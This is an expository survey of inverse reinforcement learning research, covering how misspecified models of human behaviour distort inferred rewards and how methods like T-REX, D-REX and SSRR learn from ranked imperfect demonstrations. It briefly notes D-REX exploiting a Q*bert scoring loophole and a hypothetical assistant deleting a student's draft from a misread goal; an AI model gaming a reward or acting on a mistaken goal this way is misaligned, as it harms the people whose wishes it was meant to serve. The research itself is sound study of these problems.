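The STARC distance is useful because it tracks regret. Suppose a car switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under R₂. The loss under R₁ is at most U·d(R₁, R₂) times the gap between the best and worst policies, where U is a constant for the environment. A similar lower bound guarantees that some such switch causes a loss at least proportional to the distance. Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with about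 0.78 for the two best-known earlier measures.

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate asked in 2024 whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the reward. They proved that a model can guarantee this for small changes in the policy only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. For example, two drivers with b = 1 might have w = 0.01 and w = −0.01. The first goes fast 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%, but their reward functions are opposites, so the distance between those functions is 1. A learner whose estimate of the policy is off by one percentage point could mistake one driver for the other.

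Excluding reward functions that are close to zero would not rule out drivers like these, who hardly care about speed, because a reward function can be large without influencing any choice. A driver who gets 10.01 for going fast and 9.99 for going slow behaves like the first driver, and one with the two numbers swapped behaves like the second. We could instead set a minimum for the part of the reward that affects choices, but then the learner would have to know in advance that the driver cares about speed one way or the other.

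### Why a tiny error in the discount factor can matter

Potential shaping cancels out only at the person's own discount factor, so assuming the wrong discount factor can cause trouble even when preferences are strong. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.89 might be able to take a detour along a motorway, which they have to leave one step after joining. One possible reward function gives −1 for joining and 0 for everything else. Another gives −891 for joining and 1,000 for leaving. The person values the detour at −1 under both, because 0.89 × 1,000 = 890, so they behave the same way. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 900 − 891 = 9 under the second reward function. A car that discounts at 0.9 would therefore take the detour under the second reward function but not the first.

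A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 sees the same behaviour under both rewards, so it has to return the same answer, which cannot be close to both. Skalse and Abate show that two such rewards can be as much as 1 apart, so the learner's answer may be at least 0.5 from the true one. This holds for any two different discount factors, however similar, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, the charge and the payment have to be larger. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to similar policies, but the later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

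Slightly wrong transition probabilities are just as dangerous, because rewards redistributed among an action's possible outcomes keep the same average only under the true probabilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Both functions reverse the signs for moves to the left. They produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid, but a learner whose model omits slipping will treat them as exact opposites.

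A wrong noise parameter, by contrast, only rescales the reward, so it is harmless by this standard. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how suboptimal such a demonstrator appears. The bound grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so a 10% mismatch enters the bound as 0.01 and a 50% mismatch as 0.25.

This reassurance applies to a single demonstrator whose policy the learner knows completely, and whose noise parameter is the same everywhere. Suppose a driver with w = 1 is attentive on the motorway (b = 2) and careless in town (b = 0.5). A learner that assumes b = 1 throughout will infer that the driver likes speed four times as much on the motorway as in town. With several demonstrators, differences in noise can also bias the result toward the more consistent ones. If a driver with w = 2 and b = 1 and another with w = −2 and b =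 0.25 supply equal amounts of data, the pooled driving is fast 62.5% of the time. The learner infers w = 0.26, a preference for speed, although the two drivers have equally strong and opposite preferences.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The theorems are consistent because they measure error differently. The drivers with w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 are at the maximum STARC distance, but the squared difference between their parameters is only 0.0004. Which measure matters depends on how the car uses the inferred reward. If it weighs the driver's wishes against a passenger's, the difference between these two drivers matters little, because both are nearly indifferent. If it only maximises the inferred reward, it will do the opposite of what one of them wants. That driver loses only 0.02 per choice, but this is the most they could lose. The measures disagree in the opposite direction for w = 2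 and w = 100, where the STARC distance is 0 and the squared difference is 9,604.

The range of possible rewards probably matters more. The learner in the grid experiments had one unknown number, the value of the goal, so it could not have inferred a reward function that subtracts 891 and then adds 1,000. A wrong discount factor could only raise or lower its estimate of that value. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the rewards can remove their negative results. If only one transition carries any reward, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. Such a restriction helps only if the person's real goal satisfies it.

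Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one parameter setting fits best. That is reasonable when the parameters give the position of a landing pad, but it fails for a neural network, where swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the reward function. The assumption of strong log-concavity fails for the same reason. Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions and call log-concavity "rather opaque".

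Hong and colleagues bound an average error, but a single bad pair of reward functions breaks Skalse and Abate's guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost all others. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely reward functions, such as simple ones, and checking whether the model is robust within that set. Neither group shows that human goals belong to such a set.

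Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 fit both accounts. According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments showed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. A better model of a pilot should therefore help a robot work out where the pilot wants to land. A nearly correct model is much less reassuring when a learner has to infer what a person wants in general, because the result then depends on what the learner assumes about the form of the reward.

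### Options the person never considered

Even when few things are unknown, the learner can infer the wrong preferences. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but the shopper never noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

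The error is in the choice set, the list of options from which the person chose. The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over this list, so a wrong list distorts the inference even when everything else in the model is right. Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four simulated grids with lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route they had considered, and the robot inferred two weights, one for lava and one for each step taken. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. Here "best route" means the best on either list:

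| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most mistakes about the choice set did not change the robot's behaviour. The losses in the first two rows cancel out exactly, because swapping the person's choice set with the robot's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is 0 whenever each mistake is as likely as its swapped version and the person would choose the same route from either set.

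The largest losses are in the last row, reaching 24.7 in the worst case. Suppose the person knows only two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. The robot overlooks the other bad route but believes the person could have taken several shorter and cleaner ones. The chosen route then looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that the person prefers lava and long routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes it less likely to overlook one the person considered. But a long list does not help in the peanut example, where the problem is an option the shopper never saw.

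Most of these choice sets were random, but one experiment based them on a plausible human habit. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people think of a goal as the end of a journey. The robot also considered a route that avoided both the lava and the goal, and lost 0.666 as a result.

All this is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, because a seemingly small mistake in the model can have a large effect on the behaviour it predicts. Suppose the robot, given the shopper's true preferences, would predict that they buy the cheap packet 98.2% of the time. The shopper in fact always buys the expensive one, so the divergence is about 4, and the bound allows a large error in the reward. In practice, then, it is better to judge a behavioural model by how well it would predict someone whose goals we already know than by how realistic its assumptions sound.

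More recent work has found similar problems when the model is wrong about what people know or notice. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider records that omit something the decision-maker saw. A doctor's nearly optimal treatment can then look like a mistake, and the inferred reward may be misleading. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal.

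A learner can sometimes tell that its model of the person is wrong because the model fits the behaviour poorly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a standard learner could not capture the behaviour of a simulated driver with limited attention, even after fitting the rewards, the noise level, the rate of random choices and the discount factor together. In the discounting and slippery-grid examples, the wrong model fits perfectly, so the learner cannot detect the error this way.

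People may also change while the learner is watching. The half-trained pilots in Lunar Lander each had a fixed policy, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error generally assume one. Someone who is still improving has no single policy for the learner to explain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to the sensitivity results by training the learner on data to predict rewards from behaviour, however suboptimal, rather than fixing a behavioural model in advance.

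## Can a learner model people's systematic errors?

Someone who smokes every day may want to quit and regret every cigarette. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise will predict this person's next cigarette quite well but also conclude that they value smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue that a behavioural model should explicitly include systematic errors. A learner cannot separate these errors from goals using behaviour alone, so it has to assume something in advance about one or the other.

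### Two walks past a donut shop

Evans and colleagues imagine people walking around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest path towards the café, but reaches a donut branch just before it and goes in. Her route is a mistake whichever she prefers, because the other donut branch was closer to where she started, and she could have reached the café by walking on.

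Hyperbolic discounting can explain why a person sets out for one reward but takes another on the way. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This multiplier changes most steeply when the reward is close, so preferences can reverse along the path. Suppose Alice has k = 1 and values a donut at 4 and a meal at the café at 10. At the start, the nearest donut is 3 steps away and the café is 6, so the donut is worth 4/4 = 1 and the meal 10/7 ≈ 1.43, and Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second donut branch, the café is still 2 steps away. The donut is now worth 4 and the meal only 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she eats the donut. With an ordinary discount factor, each step along this path would raise both values by the same proportion, and she would not change her mind.

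Alice is a "naive" planner, who expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", and foresees that she would give in to the donuts. If a detour that avoids them takes 8 steps, the meal is still worth 10/9 ≈ 1.11 to her at the start, which is more than the nearest donut is worth, so she takes the detour.

To infer what such people want, Evans and colleagues describe each person by a list of unknowns θ. It contains how much the person likes each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, whether they discount naively, sophisticatedly or not at all, their impatience k, and how noisily they choose. Bayes' rule then gives

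P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ)·P(θ)

where P(θ) treats all values within certain limits as equally likely. A program runs the planner for every combination of values on a grid, and gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed route more probable.

The program infers from Alice's walk alone that she either chooses very noisily or plans naively. If she is naive, she must like the café more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not enough to resist them. In the example above, the meal would have to be worth between 7 and 12.

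Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop along the way was closed. The program keeps both explanations and links what it infers about her tastes to what she believed. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route suggests that she loves noodles, but if she thought it was closed, her route is no evidence either way about whether she likes them.

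The benefit of modeling time inconsistency is clearest when the learner observes several walks. In one example, a person eats at the donut store twice and once takes a long detour to eat at the café. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because it can explain the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation.

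Fifty people who saw the same three walks were similarly divided. The 54% who chose the café are compatible with an even split, given a margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go to the café on two earlier occasions. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who did not see the earlier visits, explained the routes in their own words. Their explanations matched the program's results on the three most plausible of four kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences more plausible than time inconsistency.

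These experiments show that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not whether it finds the right goals, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no goals to check against. If people consistently misjudge each other, a program that makes the same mistakes will score well. Evans and colleagues describe a better standard as a priority for later work.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, extend this approach to people whose beliefs become wrong because they forget. In a navigation task, their method uses a user's actions to estimate how limited the user's memory is and what the user currently believes, but it does not infer an unknown goal. It keeps many guesses about the memory limit and, for each of them, many guesses about the beliefs.

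### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues had to write each possible bias into the program, and a list of biases can leave out the one that matters. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, an error known as the planning fallacy. A learner programmed to account only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

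"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tries to learn a person's planner from data. It assumes that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, but a learner could still reverse both the planner and the reward. The paper therefore also assumes either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

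Their model of the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network repeatedly updates each square's value from the values of its neighbours. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, the learner can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network in small steps until its policies match the demonstrator's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

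When the rewards for 7,000 tasks are known, the learner trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and infers the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, so it starts out near-optimal. It then uses the network to infer provisional rewards and adjusts both together to fit 8,000 tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. An agent then optimised the inferred reward, and its score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that it earned. Averaged over groups of demonstrators, the scores were:

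| Learner | Five biased demonstrators | The same five with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.4 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.5 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| Network and rewards adjusted together | 86.6 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 95.3 | 56.0 | 71.9 |

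Learning the planner looks good in the last column, but less so in the others. When demonstrators were biased but not noisy, it did no better than assuming that they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker who still reaches the best square reveals where that square is, which is enough to do well in these grids. An exact planner that ignored the biases did better than either approach, because the network does not plan very well. With noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner sometimes earned less than 9%.

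The clearest success was with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network trained on known rewards scored about 98.5% and 98.8%, while neither fixed assumption did better than 77.3%. But it needed a large set of examples (7,000) of what the demonstrator wanted, which is what we are trying to infer.

Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the network and the rewards together without first making the network near-optimal. For the optimal demonstrator, this version correctly predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, where the walls had moved but the rewards had not, and the version with the near-optimal start predicted 63.6%. Yet the rewards inferred without that start earned 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for those inferred with it. Selecting by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing useful about the goal.

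Even the high scores are evidence that the agent performed well, not that it fully recovered the reward function. It can earn most of the available reward by finding the best square while misjudging all the others.

### When mistakes reveal a preference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, look at biases more systematically, starting from the Bellman update. This is the rule that an optimal planner applies to every state until the values stop changing:

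V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

A person can depart from this rule at each of its parts:

| Part of the rule | What changes | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Becomes an average weighted towards better actions | Noisy choice |
| Transition probabilities | Raised to a power n and rescaled | Exaggerated control over events, if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Weighted by exp(ω × value of the outcome) | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
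| Reward | Becomes log(1 + R) for gains and −c·log(1 + \|R\|) for losses | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
| Sum of present and future reward | Becomes the larger of the present reward and a weighted average of both | Caring about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | A smaller γ, a hyperbolic curve, or only h rounds of updating | Impatience or short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. They used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and the learner computed the probability of each function from the simulated person's actions. A learner that ignored the actions would give the true reward function a probability of 1/64. When the simulated person had a systematic bias, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do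 worse than that.

In one of their grids, for example, a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby reward because a much larger one is too far away to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the walker compared the two, so it infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large, and it becomes more confident in this error as it sees more walks like this.

An imperfect model of the bias can still help. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias often beat the Boltzmann learner even when it got the bias's strength wrong. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also hurt performance less than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

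When the learner does have the right model, it can learn more from a biased person than from an optimal one. An optimal driver who likes speed always goes fast, however much they like it. A Boltzmann driver with b = 1 goes slow by mistake about 18 times in 1,000 if w = 2, but only two or three times in 1,000 if w = 3, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues use a choice like this to prove that Boltzmann behaviour can identify one of arbitrarily many reward functions when optimal behaviour gives no information about which is right. But the learner has to know b already, and the proof assumes it also knows the person's exact policy. A real learner might need to see thousands of choices to tell w = 2 from w = 3 reliably.

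Systematic biases can help in the same way. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than optimal behaviour at some strength, given enough data, and optimism was the most informative. Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging between two cars, with four possible weights on maintaining speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they gave speed a high weight.

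The learner's average loss, −log of the probability it gave to the true weight, was 1.383 for the seven-step drivers. Guessing evenly among the four weights gives 1.386, so it had learned almost nothing. The loss fell to 0.824 for the five-step drivers and 0.690 for the three-step drivers, for whom the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of about one half. In these simulations, a driver's bias can help the learner infer the driver's true goal, provided the learner knows exactly how far ahead the driver plans.

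A second method, which estimated the weights directly, gave a less tidy result. For the seven-step drivers, its weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 with the true ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A car that optimised these weights nevertheless scored 0.856, on a scale where 1 is the best possible driving and 0 is continuing straight ahead at constant speed. The car drove fairly well with a badly wrong idea of what the driver wanted. (Chan and colleagues had also started this method's search at the true weights, an advantage it would not have in practice.)

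### Habits

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, so past behaviour cannot improve its predictions once the reward is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model and knows the commuter only wants a short walk will still predict route B on the fifth day.

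Their alternative is to assume that people choose a whole policy and then keep to it:

P(π) ∝ exp( β·J(π) )

Here J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns, and β serves as the noise parameter. Better policies are more likely, but a person with a slightly bad policy will keep making the same mistakes.

Suppose 10% of commuters usually take route A, 90% usually take route B, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. The chance that a randomly chosen commuter takes A on the first day is 18%. If that commuter takes A four days in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that A is their habit, and the chance that they take it on the fifth day is about 90%. A Boltzmann model that started at 18% would still predict 18% on the fifth day.

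Real policies are too complicated to list like this. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random list of 1,000 numbers into a policy, rewarding it for policies that were good and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies and trained another network to predict each one's next action from its earlier actions.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network directly on other people's recorded play, although it used no human play from before the episode it was predicting. Part of the gap came from the many moments when players did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the Boltzmann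 model improved, but it was still worse than the other two.

The policy distribution also improved cooperation. An artificial partner trained with it did consistently better than one trained with the Boltzmann model, although both played with a simulated human rather than a real person. Giving the partner a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference.

Laidlaw and Dragan gave the learner the reward, so none of this tests whether it can recover a goal. They argue that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known will not find the right reward when it is unknown, and they expect their better model to help. That seems reasonable, but if the learner does not know the reward, the commuter's four days on route A could still reflect either a habit or a liking for the scenery. The policy distribution would at least stop the learner from counting those days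 as four independent pieces of evidence about the commuter's taste.

Habits also change as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who improve over time, either approaching a Boltzmann policy or eventually doing as well on average as the best fixed strategy. It proves that some methods can infer their preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

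### What a driver notices

A driver from southern California may have learned to pay little attention to ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models such a driver as choosing which objects to think about, then planning as if nothing else were there. The probability of attending to a set of objects C in situation s is

P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) )

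V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, |C| is the number of objects the driver has to keep in mind, and H is a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. The learner is given the driver's reward and infers the biases that best explain the driving.

The researchers first used a simple grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, where a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the trips to a standard learner. The learner started with the real rewards but could add a bonus for driving on ice, and another for ice between two cones. The simulated driver used two icy patches about equally often, but the driver model fitted by the learner used mainly the first, moved more erratically, and sometimes missed the destination.

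The failure depends on the learner having few rewards to try. If it could have assigned a separate reward to every action in every square, it could have matched the driver's choices, but those rewards would not have shown that the driver had overlooked the ice.

The attention model recovered some biases much better than others. With 125 trips from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated their biases about ice and cones well, but not their biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to the cars whatever their bias, so the bias hardly affects what they do. The researchers also simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. Twelve minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases about the positions and movements of other vehicles. The other vehicles followed recorded human routes, but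 the researchers simulated the drivers under study and knew their biases and rewards, so these tests don't show whether the method can recover unknown goals.

Asking the demonstrator for more demonstrations can help a robot learn about features they neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models the demonstrator with a separate noise parameter for each feature of the task, since someone may be careful about one thing and careless about another. The robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, then treats these as stronger evidence about those features than the old demonstrations.

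### How far ahead people look

People also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this using data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

Kim and colleagues start from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function to distinguish a person's actions from those of an artificial policy, while training the policy to earn that reward. They train several policies for each participant, all with the same reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 on foot and from 12 to 24 on the highway, and uses a rough estimate for later rewards. Another network sets the weight of each policy according to the current situation.

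The table gives the percentage of participants' actions that each model predicted correctly in episodes it had not seen:

| Model | Crossing on foot | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Several planning depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Several planning depths, mixture varies with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

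About two thirds of the improvement on foot, and half of it on the highway, came from using several planning depths instead of one. The rest came from letting the mixture of depths vary within an episode. Behaviour cloning still predicted individual actions best, though a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well on the highway. But the new model came slightly closer than behaviour cloning to participants' success rates when it played whole episodes itself.

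It is less clear that the inferred depths measure how far ahead people really look. More anxious participants varied their planning depth less when crossing the road, but the correlation was only −0.295 and was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for how well people scored. On the highway, participants who reported acting more impulsively changed their depth more when another car was near, but estimates of who changed it most were inconsistent across repeated training runs.

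The new model predicted behaviour better, but the rewards it inferred were similar to those from standard adversarial IRL. The average correlations between the two sets of rewards were about 0.75 on foot and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly lower than those between repeated runs of the new model. The policies also received some fixed rewards, such as a penalty for crashing, so the learner did not have to infer the whole goal from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe the inferred reward as a summary of a participant's behaviour in one environment, not as the participant's true reward.

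## Can a learner do better than its demonstrators?

A standard IRL learner looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. If the demonstrations are poor, an agent that optimises this reward will perform about as badly as the demonstrators. Modelling their errors can help, but only if the learner knows roughly what kind of errors they make. When several demonstrators want the same thing and differ only in skill, the learner can also learn by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

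### Learning from ranked attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward function that explains why some attempts rank above others. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network that gives every state a reward r(s). Let J(τ) be the total reward along an attempt τ. If attempt j ranks above attempt i, the network should predict this order with high probability, where

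P(j beats i) = exp(J(τⱼ)) / ( exp(J(τᵢ)) + exp(J(τⱼ)) )

This is the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, applied to a choice between two whole attempts. Training minimises −log P, summed over all ranked pairs. If the better attempt totals 3 and the worse one totals 1, the predicted probability of the right order is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 2.13.

In Ng and Russell's theory, a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. But it gives either ordering of a pair a probability of one half, so any strict ranking is evidence against it. The learner doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrators took or how the environment works. Once it has a reward function, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises that reward.

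Twelve attempts give only 66 pairs to compare, so T-REX cuts the attempts into thousands of short clips and ranks each clip by the attempt it came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, since a good attempt can contain a bad stretch.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrators were artificial agents at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked their games by the real score:

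| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although each result comes from the best of three training runs. A method that imitated the same demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. When T-REX learned from human novices, it beat the best player in three of five games but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires players to find their way through a maze.

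The researchers also used simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. The best of the weakest demonstrations for a one-legged robot, Hopper, covered a distance of 3.7. T-REX reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. With a four-legged robot, Ant, it managed only 7.3 when the best demonstration had covered 54.6. (The robots also received a fixed penalty for using too much force, so T-REX did not have to learn the whole reward.)

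T-REX often did about as well when Brown and colleagues ranked the robots' attempts by when they occurred during training, assuming that later attempts were better. A learner might therefore be able to infer a goal by watching someone practise.

### When extrapolation works

A second 2019 paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrators. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and differs from the true reward by at most ε in any state. The learner's policy is then better than the demonstrators' average if

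J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left side is the gap, under the true reward, between the best possible return and the demonstrators' average return. ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's expected discounted total between the optimal policy and the learner's policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned reward is off by up to 0.05, the last term is 10% of the largest possible return. The demonstrators must fall short of the best return by more than this 10%, so good demonstrators are harder to beat.

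Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward. It is also hard to meet, because ε is the largest error across all states, including those no demonstrator reached.

Rankings can reduce the error because they also show how two worse attempts compare, which rules out reward functions that optimal demonstrations leave open. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that comparisons constrain the reward more tightly than optimal demonstrations do. Brown and colleagues calculate that about seven random constraints on the feature weights would rule out 99% of possible reward functions, though they note that drawing such constraints at random is infeasible in practice.

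T-REX has a harder task, because it may see only poor attempts. Suppose we rank three drives from best to worst, at 60, 50 and 40 km/h. The driver may want to go as fast as possible, or may want to go at 70. Both goals explain the ranking, but a car that optimises the first will drive at its top speed. The ranking shows that faster was better among the demonstrations, but the learner has to assume how far beyond 60 that continues.

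### Making rankings by adding noise

Ranking attempts by hand is tedious, and recorded demonstrations often come without rankings. D-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, generates rankings automatically. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then makes the policy choose a random action some of the time. In the Atari experiments, the policy acted randomly 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and played 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games played with less randomness above those played with more, then trains a reward function on these rankings, as T-REX does.

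This works only if the copy does better than chance and gets worse as noise increases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a learner needs some assumption of this kind, and this one is mild.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight out of nine tasks. In Breakout, for example, it scored 95, compared with 59 for the best demonstration. It fell short only in Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q*bert, its average gain over the best Atari demonstration was 39%. To check whether D-REX had merely learned to reward survival, Brown and colleagues compared it with an agent that earned one point for every time step. That agent did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

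D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, with three attempts, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle attempt's total reward is halfway between the other two. If one attempt has no noise and another is completely random, the middle one gets the same total whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

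Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in ten games and robot tasks, and found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, and the four constants set the curve's height, steepness and position. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR, fits this curve without knowing the true reward. It first applies adversarial IRL to the demonstrations to get a provisional reward function and policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting attempts with the provisional reward, and fits the curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward function whose total for each attempt matches the curve. Chen and colleagues also add noise during adversarial training so that the provisional reward is more reliable for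 bad attempts.

On three simulated robots, SSRR's rewards had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Part of the difference came from the noisy attempts. On Hopper, D-REX's correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.88 when it used those generated for SSRR.

Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, while D-REX's earned 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards had the highest correlation with the true one, which a real user could not do. They also taught a robot arm to play a topspin shot in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. Its successful shots returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator, but a quarter of its shots failed.

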